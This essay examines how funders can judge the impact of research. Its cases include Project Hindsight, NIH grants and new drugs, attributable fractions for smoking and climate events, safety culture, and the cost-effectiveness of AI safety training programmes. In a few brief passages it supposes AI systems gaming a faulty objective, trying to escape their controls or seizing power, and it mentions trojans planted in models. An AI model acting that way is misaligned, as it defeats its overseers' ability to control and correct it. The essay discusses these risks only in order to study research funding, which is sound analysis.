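All three studies began with successful innovations and show where they came from, but a funder wants to know how likely a project is to succeed, and the two can favor different kinds of research. Imagine a country with 900 curiosity-driven projects and 100 mission-driven ones, where an important innovation draws on seven of the first kind and three of the second. Tracing the innovation back would give curiosity-driven research 70% of the credit, even though a mission-driven project was almost four times as likely to contribute.

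Hindsight's investigators knew about this problem, but they had no control group and thought it would be very hard to assemble one because they could not define failed research. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, but it produced a lot of technology for later systems. Between 2004 and 2006, another group applied the same approach to a tank, a helicopter and two missiles. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) draws lessons from how these weapons got from conceptual design to full-scale production. Since all four reached production, the lessons have the same weakness.

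### What the planners did not foresee

Hindsight also tests backchaining, because weapon designers start from a requirement. On the whole, the results favour that approach. Of Hindsight's events, 61% had a specific system requirement as their objective, although some scientists hold that breakthroughs have no theory of impact in advance. More than 85% of the technological events came after someone working on an application had defined the problem.

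The planners were much worse at listing all the steps. In at least three cases (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft), the Defense Department began development after receiving mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of the events for Lance and 60% of those for Minuteman II took place after development had started. The investigators thought that designers had extrapolated from their experience, and that with more advanced weapons they had to extrapolate further and were too optimistic more often.

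These engineers were improving a kind of machine they had built before, and they could test whether it worked on a range. A backward chain that ends in the survival of humanity probably has more missing steps, and its author may not find out which ones. Hindsight's planners could also recover from their mistakes, because they had the money and time to do the missing research once they noticed the gap. The sample contained no abandoned weapons, so it omits the cases in which nobody managed to fill the gap.

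Expert opinion was an unreliable guide to which ideas would fill the gaps. The investigators looked closely at a sample of the scientific events and found a common pattern in which a researcher's peers knew about the approach but disagreed sharply about its merit, so the researcher left and found money elsewhere. In at least four cases, the disputed idea became the dominant technology. The investigators concluded that every field should have several independent sources of funding.

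### New drugs and low-scoring grants

More recently, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined which drugs had depended on grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, would not have made if its budget had been about 40% smaller. They published the study in *Science* in 2025, when the Trump administration was proposing a cut of that size.

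The study that Clancy describes in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* uses the scores that reviewers give every NIH grant application. The economists who ran it took the scores from 1980 to 2007 and labelled the lowest-scoring 40% of funded grants "at risk". US regulators approved 557 drugs between 2000 and 2023, according to Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), and the economists searched the patents on each for two kinds of link to NIH grants. A link is direct if the patent states that an NIH grant supported the invention, and indirect if the patent cites a paper that came out of an NIH grant.

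The results are in Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research*.

| Type of link | Drugs linked to any NIH grant | Drugs linked to an at-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the patent acknowledges the grant | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Indirect: the patent cites a paper the grant funded | 59.4% | 51.4% |

Direct links connect 14 drugs to at-risk grants, and indirect links connect about 286, or 20 times as many. The two counts therefore give very different impressions of how many drugs the world would lack if the NIH had been smaller. News coverage concentrated on the larger number. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* described the threatened research as crucial for several well-known drugs, including the leukaemia treatment Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada. In a passage that appears in MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life changing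 medicines*, the economists wrote more cautiously of "extensive connections" between medical advances and the at-risk grants.

Such a connection doesn't show that the drug would never have existed without the funding. An inventor may cite a paper because the patent needs background, or because a lawyer or patent examiner wanted it included, without having learned anything from it. If the inventor did use the paper, another might have served as well. Even if no other paper would have served, its authors might have found other money, or another laboratory might have made the same discovery two years later, in which case the cut would only have delayed the drug. In the chain formula, a citation shows that a path existed, but doesn't supply the probabilities along it or B, the benefit that would have come about anyway.

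The larger number is high partly because one citation is enough to link a drug to an at-risk grant. Among the drugs whose patents cite any NIH-funded paper, about 87% have patents that cite at least one from an at-risk grant. Suppose each drug's patents cite six NIH-funded papers, and each paper has an independent 30% chance of having come from an at-risk grant. The chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. We would therefore expect a figure near 87% even if at-risk grants had produced less than a third of the papers. By the same test, the higher-scoring grants would probably be linked to most of these drugs as well. The shares for the two groups of grants could then add up to well over 100%, which is the same problem as with the 50 advances in Minuteman II.

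Citations can also miss research that an invention depended on. Patents seldom cite very common laboratory methods or the research that trained the inventor. The economists also left out vaccines, medical devices and drugs made from living cells. The true loss could therefore be larger than the 14 drugs with direct links, or smaller, since another funder might have supported the same inventions.

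A better test would compare applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally promising, so a difference in the number of drugs that followed would be reasonable evidence of the funding's effect. But the result would apply only to grants near the cutoff, and the comparison would miss any benefit that spread to both groups.

Still, the makers of half of these drugs had some reason to cite papers that came from grants reviewers had ranked in the bottom 40%. These indirect links, together with the disputed ideas in Hindsight, are a reason not to assume that the lowest-ranked part of a research budget is worthless.

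### Nothing to take apart

A Hindsight team could start from a torpedo and someone who had designed it, and Azoulay and his colleagues could start from a list of approved drugs. Research that prevents a catastrophe leaves an investigator no such object or event to start from. If a government spends 20 years on methods for detecting engineered viruses and no engineered pandemic occurs, the methods may have discouraged an attacker, or perhaps nobody was planning an attack.

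Investigators can still trace the intermediate products. They could break the detectors down into components and find the research behind each one, much as Hindsight did with radar. This would show who deserves credit for the detectors, but not how much safer they made people. Estimating that would require a measured rate like the one for asteroid impacts, and nobody has such a rate for engineered pandemics that would kill everyone.

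Near misses are another starting point. If doctors contain an outbreak after 200 cases, investigators can trace the success back to the test that identified the virus, and then to the research behind the test. But near misses are a biased sample of what protection does, because they leave out the work that kept disasters from starting.

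## Smoking, storms and safety culture: effects seen only in aggregate

When people give up smoking, fewer of them die of lung cancer, but nobody can identify the ones who would have died. Health researchers instead compare death rates in large groups of smokers and non-smokers to calculate how many deaths smoking adds. Some AI safety researchers argue that much of the work that lowers existential risk also has effects that can be seen only in aggregate, and that funders who ask how each project directly reduces the risk will overlook this work.

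### The case against asking for a direct link

Hendrycks and Mazeika base the argument on how engineers investigate accidents. Older methods start from the accident and work back to a root cause, the single fault that set off the rest. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. An investigator looking for a root cause could stop there. But the company had pressed its officers to leave port quickly, and had refused captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. A researcher who has to name the exact failure their work prevents will tend to study direct causes, like the open doors, and ignore indirect ones, like the pressure to sail.

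Hendrycks and Mazeika add that causes in complex systems often feed back on one another. If a ferry company rushes its departures for a year without an accident, its managers may conclude that rushing is safe and press the crews harder. A one-way chain from cause to accident can't represent this feedback.

Researchers can sometimes calculate effects that involve feedback. Epidemiologists model outbreaks, in which each infection changes the chance of the next, and estimate how many cases a vaccine would prevent. They can do this because they have data on earlier outbreaks. Backward reasoning can also reach diffuse causes if the planner keeps going. Someone who asks what would stop ferries from sailing with open doors will think of the warning light. If they then ask what would make a company pay for the light, they will think of its managers. The method goes wrong when people stop at the first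 cause they find or trace only one chain of causes.

The usual examples of diffuse effects come from outside AI. Children in richer countries are less likely to die young, though nobody can attribute one child's survival to national income. Smoking causes cancer, though a particular smoker might have developed it anyway. People with higher IQs do better on tests, though nobody can show that a high IQ produced a particular correct answer. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions would make extreme weather less common, though supposedly nobody can attribute a particular hurricane to climate change.

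These examples are not equally good. The third is partly circular, because an IQ score summarizes someone's answers to test questions. National wealth prevents child deaths largely by paying for vaccines, clean water, schooling and the like, and researchers can trace each of these to fewer deaths. Sri Lanka and Costa Rica reached low child mortality while still fairly poor, after investing early in health care and education. So some diffuse effects are made up of traceable ones, and a funder who identifies these can pay for the best of them directly.

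Supporters of diffuse work acknowledge that dropping the demand for a direct link also has a drawback. Research only loosely connected to its purpose can drift away from it, particularly when the researchers never cared much about that purpose. A team might begin measuring how reliable image classifiers are because reliability could matter for dangerous systems later, but ten years on, its successors may be competing for higher scores on the same pictures. Someone who still cares about the original aim therefore has to keep checking whether the work serves it.

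### How much lung cancer smoking explains

The relative risk, RR, is the risk of an outcome among people exposed to something, divided by the risk among similar people without the exposure. The attributable fraction among the exposed is

(RR − 1)/RR

If RR is 4, one of every four cases among exposed people would have happened anyway and the other three are extra, so the fraction is three quarters.

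In *Relationship of tobacco smoking to cause-specific mortality*, Joshy, Soga and colleagues (2025) followed 178,169 Australians aged 45 or over for about nine years, during which 13,608 of them died. After adjusting for differences such as income and education, they found that current smokers died of lung cancer at 17.85 times the rate of people who had never smoked, which means that about 94% of lung cancer deaths among current smokers (16.85/17.85) were attributable to smoking. For dementia the ratio was only 1.64, which gives 39%, with a statistical uncertainty range of 12% to 58%. Across all causes of death, and including former smokers, they attributed 24,285 Australian deaths in 2019 to smoking, though nobody could identify which individual deaths those were.

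Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, warned against reading an attributable fraction, such as the 94% here, as the probability that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. Their example is an imaginary group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when doctors would have expected 18 cases without the radiation. The six extra cases give an attributable fraction of 6/24, or 25%.

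The radiation may have given six soldiers a leukaemia they would never have had and done nothing to the other 18, in which case it caused a quarter of the cases. Or it may have made everyone who was going to develop leukaemia do so five years sooner. In that case, six soldiers fell ill just before the end of the 20 years instead of just after, the other 18 fell ill earlier within the period, and the radiation harmed all 24. The number of cases is the same either way, so only knowledge of the biology, and not a larger study, could show which account is right.

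The difference matters in court. If a law compensates people only when exposure more likely than not caused their illness, a judge who used the 25% would award the soldiers nothing, even if the radiation had taken five healthy years from each of them. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, reported that this error had become so common that it had entered judicial precedents.

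The exposure helped to cause all of the extra cases and may also have contributed to cases that would have occurred anyway, so the share of extra cases is a minimum estimate of its contribution. For a disease as rare as lung cancer, (RR − 1)/RR is close to that share. Smoking therefore contributed to at least about 94% of the lung cancer deaths among current smokers in the Australian study, provided the adjustments were adequate. It is true but misleading to say that a smoker's lung cancer may have had another cause, whereas the same remark suits dementia much better.

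The fractions of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, as Greenland and Robins point out for asbestos and smoking. Some people develop lung cancer only because they were exposed to both, and both fractions include them. The 50 advances in the Minuteman II missile raised the same problem.

Greenland and Robins's distinction between causing an illness and bringing it forward also applies to existential risk. Suppose a safety measure postpones a catastrophe from 2040 to 2060. A funder who counts only catastrophes before 2050 will conclude that the measure prevented one, but a funder who counts up to 2100 will conclude that it achieved nothing. In an extreme example from Greenland and Robins, rabies killed practically everyone born in 1860 who developed its symptoms, but it caused no extra deaths over 120 years because they would all have died by then anyway. Where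 timing matters, they suggest measuring the years of life lost. Twenty more years of civilization would be worth a great deal, and people could use them to look for a permanent solution.

### Blaming climate change for one heatwave

Climate scientists use the same formula in a different form. If p1 is the probability of an extreme event in the present climate and p0 is its probability in a cooler one, the fraction attributable to the warming is

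1 − p0/p1

This equals (RR − 1)/RR when RR is p1/p0.

In June 2026, World Weather Attribution, a group of climate scientists, analysed a record heatwave in Western Europe before it was over. The group estimated that such hot days would have been about ten times less likely in 2003, and such hot nights more than 100 times less likely, according to Cakirtekin (2026) in *Europe's latest heat wave 'most severe' ever recorded, study finds*. The fraction of the risk attributable to warming since 2003 is therefore about 90% for the days and over 99% for the nights. Such June temperatures would have been virtually impossible in 1976, so the fraction attributable to warming since then is close to 100%.

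| Exposure and outcome | Ratio of rates or probabilities | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Current smoking and death from lung cancer | 17.85 | 94% |
| Current smoking and death from dementia | 1.64 | 39% |
| Warming since 2003 and the hot days of June 2026 | about 10 | about 90% |
| Warming since 2003 and the hot nights of June 2026 | over 100 | over 99% |

Scientists have also studied individual storms and fires. *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) cites work on the rainfall from Hurricane Harvey and Storm Boris, and *On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution* (2026) cites studies of Typhoon Odette and the Los Angeles wildfires. It is therefore out of date to say that nobody can attribute a particular hurricane or wildfire to climate change.

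However, scientists attribute an event of a certain size, and the fraction they calculate depends on how they define that event. The same week in Europe has different fractions for its days and nights. Scientists can also estimate how much hotter warming made the event. WAM's *Climate change to blame for intensity of Europe heatwave* (2026) reports that a similar June heatwave would have been about 2°C cooler by day in 2003 and 3.5°C cooler in 1976. Friederike Otto, who co-founded World Weather Attribution, said that the weather pattern was not particularly unusual but the temperatures were. Climate change could therefore have made the heatwave dangerous without producing the weather pattern.

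Nobody can observe a Europe without the warming, so scientists estimate p0 from past weather and climate models. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (Gasser, Segers and Ragone, 2026) used a single climate model to compare the world with and without human influence on the climate, to see how much that influence changed the probability and persistence of heatwaves. Such a comparison depends on the model's accuracy, but climate scientists can build their models on physical laws and check them against decades of temperature records.

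### An exam with one question

Suppose one student has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly and another has a 60% chance. On a 100-question exam, the stronger student will get about 20 more right and will almost certainly come out ahead. On a one-question exam, the stronger student does better just 32% of the time. They tie 56% of the time, and the weaker student does better the other 12%. One question is not enough to reveal the difference in ability.

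Joshy and colleagues had thousands of deaths to compare. Climate scientists have fewer extreme events of any one kind, but they have models they trust. For most existential risks, asteroids aside, researchers have neither. To estimate how much a change in the culture of AI companies lowers the risk of extinction, they would need a model of how companies, governments and future AI systems would behave with and without the change, and they would have no record of earlier catastrophes to test it on.

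Instead of direct causal analysis, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose relying on factors that have made other dangerous technologies safer. They list dozens, including design features such as backup systems and fail-safes, and organisational features such as the size of the safety team, the pressure to deliver quickly and the treatment of whistleblowers. If these have reduced accidents in aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants, they may do the same for AI. The argument needs evidence that the factors did reduce accidents, and a reason to think they will also work for AI.

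### Does safety culture prevent accidents?

Safety culture means the attitudes and beliefs about safety among the people who build or run a system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has called it "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents", in a presentation that Hendrycks and Mazeika quote. She has advised many industries, and her judgement deserves some weight, but a funder cannot work out from it how many accidents a better culture prevents.

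Psychologists have tried to measure this by surveying workers about how seriously their employer takes safety, which they call the safety climate, and comparing the answers with injury rates. In 2010 Beus, Payne, Bergman and Arthur pooled many such studies. Workplaces with better climates had fewer injuries, but past injuries predicted the climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. If a worker loses a hand, coworkers on that shift will probably rate their employer lower the next month, whether or not a bad culture caused the accident. Part of the correlation therefore comes from injuries affecting the climate, and that part is not evidence that improving the culture would prevent injuries.

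Experiments that change how people work should be more informative, but some early successes have not held up. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that had introduced a surgical checklist, partly to improve communication within teams. The death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues later examined 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists. The death rate there fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

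The first study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other improvements may have produced some of the fall. Another explanation is that the Ontario teams ticked the boxes without working any differently. Supporters of safety culture could take that as evidence that attitudes matter more than forms. But it would also mean that an organisation can adopt the visible part of a safety measure and get almost none of the benefit, which is a problem for a funder who hopes to spread good practice by publishing it.

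Even a well-measured effect may not carry over to another setting. Greenland and Robins illustrate this with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can cause severe mental disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. Where everyone eats very little of it, the fraction of cases attributable to the gene falls towards zero. Safety culture could similarly depend on its setting. It may work in aviation because crashes are public, investigators explain them, and airlines can learn from past crashes. A company building an AI system more capable than any before it has fewer past failures to learn from.

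Common accidents can also be a poor guide to rare ones. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, killing 11 people, company executives were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. Being careful on the stairs is a different habit from being careful about the pressure in an oil well, and most studies of safety climate measure something closer to the first.

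A company that punishes people for reporting problems will probably miss problems, and in AI as elsewhere, somebody has to notice a warning before they can act on it. The evidence makes safety culture a reasonable thing to work on, but it doesn't justify treating safety culture as the largest factor or putting a number on how much it reduces existential risk.

### Putting diffuse effects on a form

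Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire, separates diffuse effects from direct ones. Their running example is anomaly detection, software that detects when a system encounters an unfamiliar situation or behaves strangely. It might directly catch an AI system that is gaming a faulty objective. More diffusely, better detectors could reduce false alarms, so that operators take the remaining alarms seriously. They could also make safety features cheaper, so that companies are more likely to install them. And if a crisis makes governments want to regulate, they will have a simple and reliable method to require.

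Other questions on the sheet test these claims. One calls for a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life, or failing that, one in which it could be highly beneficial. This gives some protection against drift, because a team that can no longer describe such a scenario has probably lost sight of its purpose. Others cover whether the result is fragile, whether it depends on reliable humans, whether using it would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, and whether the work could speed up dangerous AI.

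The form does not require an estimate of how large any effect is. An author can write "safety culture" in the diffuse box, and a reader cannot tell whether the paper will change the habits of an industry or of a few graduate students. A rough calculation would help. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year if it carries out regular audits and a 2% chance if it does not. A paper makes audits cheaper, and the share of companies that run them rises from 40% to 41%. The average chance of an accident then falls from 1.60% to 1.59% a year. With 100 companies, that prevents about one accident a century. The effect would be too small to detect in accident records, but a funder could compare it with the cost of the paper, and critics could dispute each number.

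The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a different distinction, between decisive and accumulative AI risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a highly capable system seizing control. An accumulative risk grows through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Two of the hazards Hendrycks and Mazeika describe are largely accumulative. People may forget how to run things they have handed over to machines, and misinformation may erode their ability to reason.

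Kasirzadeh's terms describe the kind of catastrophe, while "direct" and "diffuse" describe how a piece of work affects the risk of it. Diffuse work can therefore lower a decisive risk, for example by making engineers at an AI company more willing to report that a system has tried to escape its controls. For accumulative risks, researchers can count some of the smaller harms, and the methods used to study smoking may show what reduces them. But they still wouldn't know how much harm a society can withstand before it collapses, so they could measure a 20% fall in AI-assisted fraud without knowing whether it had made the society any more likely to survive.

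### Should a field spread its bets?

If many factors affect a risk and nobody can measure them well, it seems natural to work on all of them. Some supporters of diffuse work argue that the field of AI safety should support many approaches, even if one looks best, for the same reason that sensible investors diversify. An investor who puts everything into the share with the highest expected return may lose it all.

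Critics reply that the comparison with investing fails. Investors accept a lower average return to make their results less variable, because losing all their savings would hurt them more than doubling them would help. A funder trying to prevent extinction wants to make it as unlikely as possible. If one plan gives humanity a 40% chance of survival and another gives it 32%, the first is better, no matter how diversified the second is.

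Some made-up cases show when spreading the money raises that probability. In the first two cases, either of two independent approaches is enough to prevent the catastrophe. The whole budget would give approach A a 40% chance of success or approach B a 30% chance. With constant returns, half the budget buys half of that chance. With diminishing returns that follow a square root, half the budget buys about 71% of that chance.

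In the other two cases, success needs both a safety method that works and companies willing to adopt it. In the first, neither exists yet, and each percent of the budget spent on either one raises its chance by one percentage point. In the second, the method already has a 20% chance of working and companies have a 50% chance of adopting it, and spending the whole budget on either one would raise its chance by 20 percentage points.

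| Situation | Chance of success, all money on the better option | Chance of success, money split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, constant returns | 40% | 32% |
| Either is enough, diminishing returns | 40% | 43% |
| Both are needed, neither exists yet | 0% | 25% |
| Both are needed, both partly in place | 20% | 18% |

Diminishing returns are a good reason to diversify, independent of variance. Hendrycks and Mazeika rely on them when they advise researchers to consider how crowded a problem is, since one more person usually adds less to a crowded problem. But returns can also increase at first. Someone working alone on a problem may get nowhere until a few colleagues join, and some safety methods may be useless until they are complete. A funder who splits money between two such methods could end up with neither completed.

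The last two rows concern the argument that safety factors multiply, so neglecting any of them ruins the result. This is right when a neglected factor would stay at zero, but the argument is weaker when other people are already working on every factor. In the last row, all the money is best spent on the method, because raising a factor from 20% to 40% doubles the product, while raising one from 50% to 70% increases it by less than half.

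Uncertainty about the approaches is another reason to support several. Suppose A would have a 40% chance of success with the full budget. B would have either a 90% chance or no chance, and the funder thinks there is a one in three chance that it is the good kind. B's average chance is 30%, so a funder who has to choose immediately should choose A. But if spending a tenth of the budget on B would reveal which kind it is, the funder should do that first and then put the rest into whichever approach looks better. If returns are constant and the money spent on the test does not itself add to the chance of success, the overall chance rises to about 51%.

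This reasoning applies to the field as a whole, and most individuals should still specialise in what they do best. It also allows for keeping a few people on approaches that look unpromising. In the late 2010s, many AI safety researchers worked on reinforcement learning, often in simulated worlds. The next big advances came from language models trained on text, and some people concluded that the field had focused too heavily on the wrong technique. But companies now use reinforcement learning extensively to train language models.

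## Training new researchers: measuring a diffuse effect by proxy

A course or fellowship in AI safety can change what someone works on for decades, but nobody will be able to link one trainee to one catastrophe that didn't happen. Evaluators therefore use proxies, such as the number of trainees who take jobs in the field or the years of research they are likely to do. A lot of money depends on these proxies. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that one team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave over $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI.

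### A unit for research

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published unusually explicit models of such programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures the programmes' benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability and peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI models harder to fool with altered inputs.

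Exchange rates convert other work into this unit. The modellers counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. They counted a year of research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, as ten years on the reference topic. For each participant they then calculated

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

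The integral runs over 60 years. A programme can increase its value by making a student more likely to become a researcher, or by moving their research to a more relevant topic. The modellers calculated the integral with and without the programme, and took the difference as the programme's benefit.

In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would start work in two years and continue until year 60. Without the programme, their research would have had no relevance to safety. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 years, or 11.6 QARYs, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

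This example treats research in 2080 as equal in value to research today. The modellers usually assume that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, because early work can shape a small field. They also thought 30% was plausible, and acknowledged that others might prefer later research because there will be more advanced AI to study. Changing only this assumption gives very different answers.

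| Effect of each year's delay on the value of research | QARYs from the programme | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 5% | 72 | 360 |
| No change | 11.6 | 58 |
| Falls by 10% | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Falls by 20% | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| Falls by 30% | 0.27 | 1.4 |

At 20%, almost 90% of a career's value comes from its first ten years, so a trainee's start date matters a great deal and their retirement date very little.

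### The 2023 results

The full models compared four student programmes with paying a very able scientist for one year, or a very able PhD student for five years, to switch to research on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1 million, before the last adjustments | QARYs per $1 million, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
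| Group at a leading university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | – | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | – | 35 |

The last adjustments, for productivity, people leaving the field and the time discount, cut the estimates by a factor of about 20 to 70 but keep the four student programmes in the same order. The programmes were already in that order at the first stage of the modelling, when they differed only in cost and number of participants. The later judgements about careers, ability and topics changed the gaps between the programmes without changing the ranking.

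The ranking depends heavily on the modellers' assumptions. The university group, which includes PhD students who will soon do research, comes first if the discount rate is very high and joint last if it is very low. The modellers also warned that two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. The scientist in the table produces 84 QARYs in one year because the modellers assumed ten times the average ability and ten times the usual relevance. If research on trojans is only as relevant as the reference topic, the scientist's figure falls from 170 QARYs per $1 million to 17.

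Few of these inputs came from data. The modellers surveyed people who run programmes and drew on the Center's staff, but they described most assumptions as imputed "second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to check the assumptions about their programme.

### What programmes have published since

Better data on what happens to trainees would improve such a model. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, looked for such data at 17 programmes. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. The best-known evaluations come from Coefficient Giving; BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses; and MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors.

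| Evaluation | Who answered | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 survey | 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to | None | 60% named a programme it funds among their top four career influences |
| MATS, 2024 report | 46% of alumni | None | 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni who chose to reply | None | Most work in AI safety |
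| BlueDot Impact | Not stated | None | 25% of graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months |

Bergal lists reasons to distrust the first result. Some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and they knew that a funder of such programmes was asking. MATS treats its 2025 survey results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply. The survey's table shows at least 83% of every cohort working at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more.

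Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. In the 2024 report, 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, either in a job or independently. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing so, the true share would be 36%. If all of them were, it would be 90%.

Funders may know more than they publish. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal studies of the fellowship's impact, but outsiders cannot check these studies.

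### Would they have come anyway?

Even a perfect count of alumni in AI safety jobs would not show how many took those jobs because of the programme. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers-advice group, reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. By the guide's reasoning, if the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers.

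This is the attributable fraction formula used for smoking, with a relative risk of 1.1. It gives 0.1/1.1, or 9%, which is about 91 careers. But 80,000 Hours assumed the ratio of 1.1, whereas epidemiologists measured the ratio for smoking. A ratio of 1.02 would give 20 careers, and a ratio of 2 would give 500.

The ratio may be low. Thomas-Walters reports that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

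Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, the same design that would improve the study of NIH grants. Programmes already have the scores, and anyone can look up most applicants' later jobs, so programmes would not have to change how they select people. For its summer 2026 round, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, scored those who passed a first screening, sent the top 600 or so to mentors and made about 120 offers.

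Comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones requires a large sample. Suppose 60% of the accepted group and 45% of the rejected group work in AI safety 18 months later. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 25 points either way. An evaluator would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, which probably means pooling several programmes or years. The comparison would also leave out a programme's strongest trainees, who may account for most of its benefit but are also the most likely to have succeeded without it.

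Kidd mainly objects that MATS aims to get people into the field sooner, as well as to bring in people who would otherwise never have come. In the 2024 report, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. The value of starting sooner depends on the discount rate. If research loses 20% of its value each year, starting six months earlier adds about 11% to the value of a career. With no discount and a 58-year career, it adds less than 1%.

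If a trainee gets a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, the field has not grown. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and managers, so junior posts may be easy to fill. 80,000 Hours replies that the best candidate is often much better than the second best. Asking hiring managers whom they would have chosen instead would help settle this, but none of the 17 programmes has published such data.

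### One career, several claimants

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. MATS's list of outcomes includes an alumnus's statement that Apollo would not exist without the fellowship. Hobbhahn agrees in the career stories that Bergal collected, but he also credits a personal grant, people who encouraged the idea and the donors who provided the starting capital.

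All of these may have been necessary, like the 50 advances in the Minuteman II missile. If MATS, the grantmaker and the donors each take full credit for Apollo, the total will count it several times.

The same thing happens across the field. In Coefficient Giving's survey, the 25 most common influences, which include writers as well as programmes, received 426 mentions from 329 people. Crediting an influence with one career for every mention would count about 30% more careers than there were people, even before subtracting people who would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot's figure also looks suspect. 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025, so unless it has grown very fast since, either nearly everyone in it has taken a BlueDot course or the two counts define the field differently.

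With a shared register of alumni, evaluators could count each person once, but dividing the credit among programmes would still not show what would happen if one programme closed.

### Useless or harmful research

A QARY measures work done, weighted by someone's opinion of the topic. Michael Dickens, in a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that safety research lowers the risk only if companies and governments adopt it. According to the review's summary, spending on adoption, such as drafting laws and briefing officials, is less than a tenth of spending on research. If adoption is the bottleneck, doubling the number of researchers might achieve very little.

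Trainees can also end up in capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. MATS acknowledged this concern in 2023, and also the worry that programmes were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. In its 2024 report, 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment and 1.4% in capabilities, a ratio of 35 to 1. In a discussion of Bergal's post, someone from MATS later gave the ratio as 8 to 1, based on tracking alumni's careers over time. The two counts may use different definitions, but alumni who had left safety work would also be less likely to answer a voluntary survey.

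If the programme produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, it does good on balance unless one capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The MATS commenter thought it would take perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers to cancel out one new safety researcher, since so many people already work on capabilities. But a ratio of jobs treats all careers as equally important. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic arguably grew out of early efforts to interest people in existential risk, which could make the overall effect of those efforts negative. Bergal replied that anyone who counts those companies must also credit the same efforts with the movement that now works on the risks, and thought the world would be worse off without it.

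### What a ranking can do

Sceptics conclude that the field has produced few demonstrable results for the money spent. Training programmes report placements, which are supposed to lead to useful research and then to lower risk, but nobody has measured whether the research lowers risk. AI companies might have done much of the same research anyway, because customers want reliable products.

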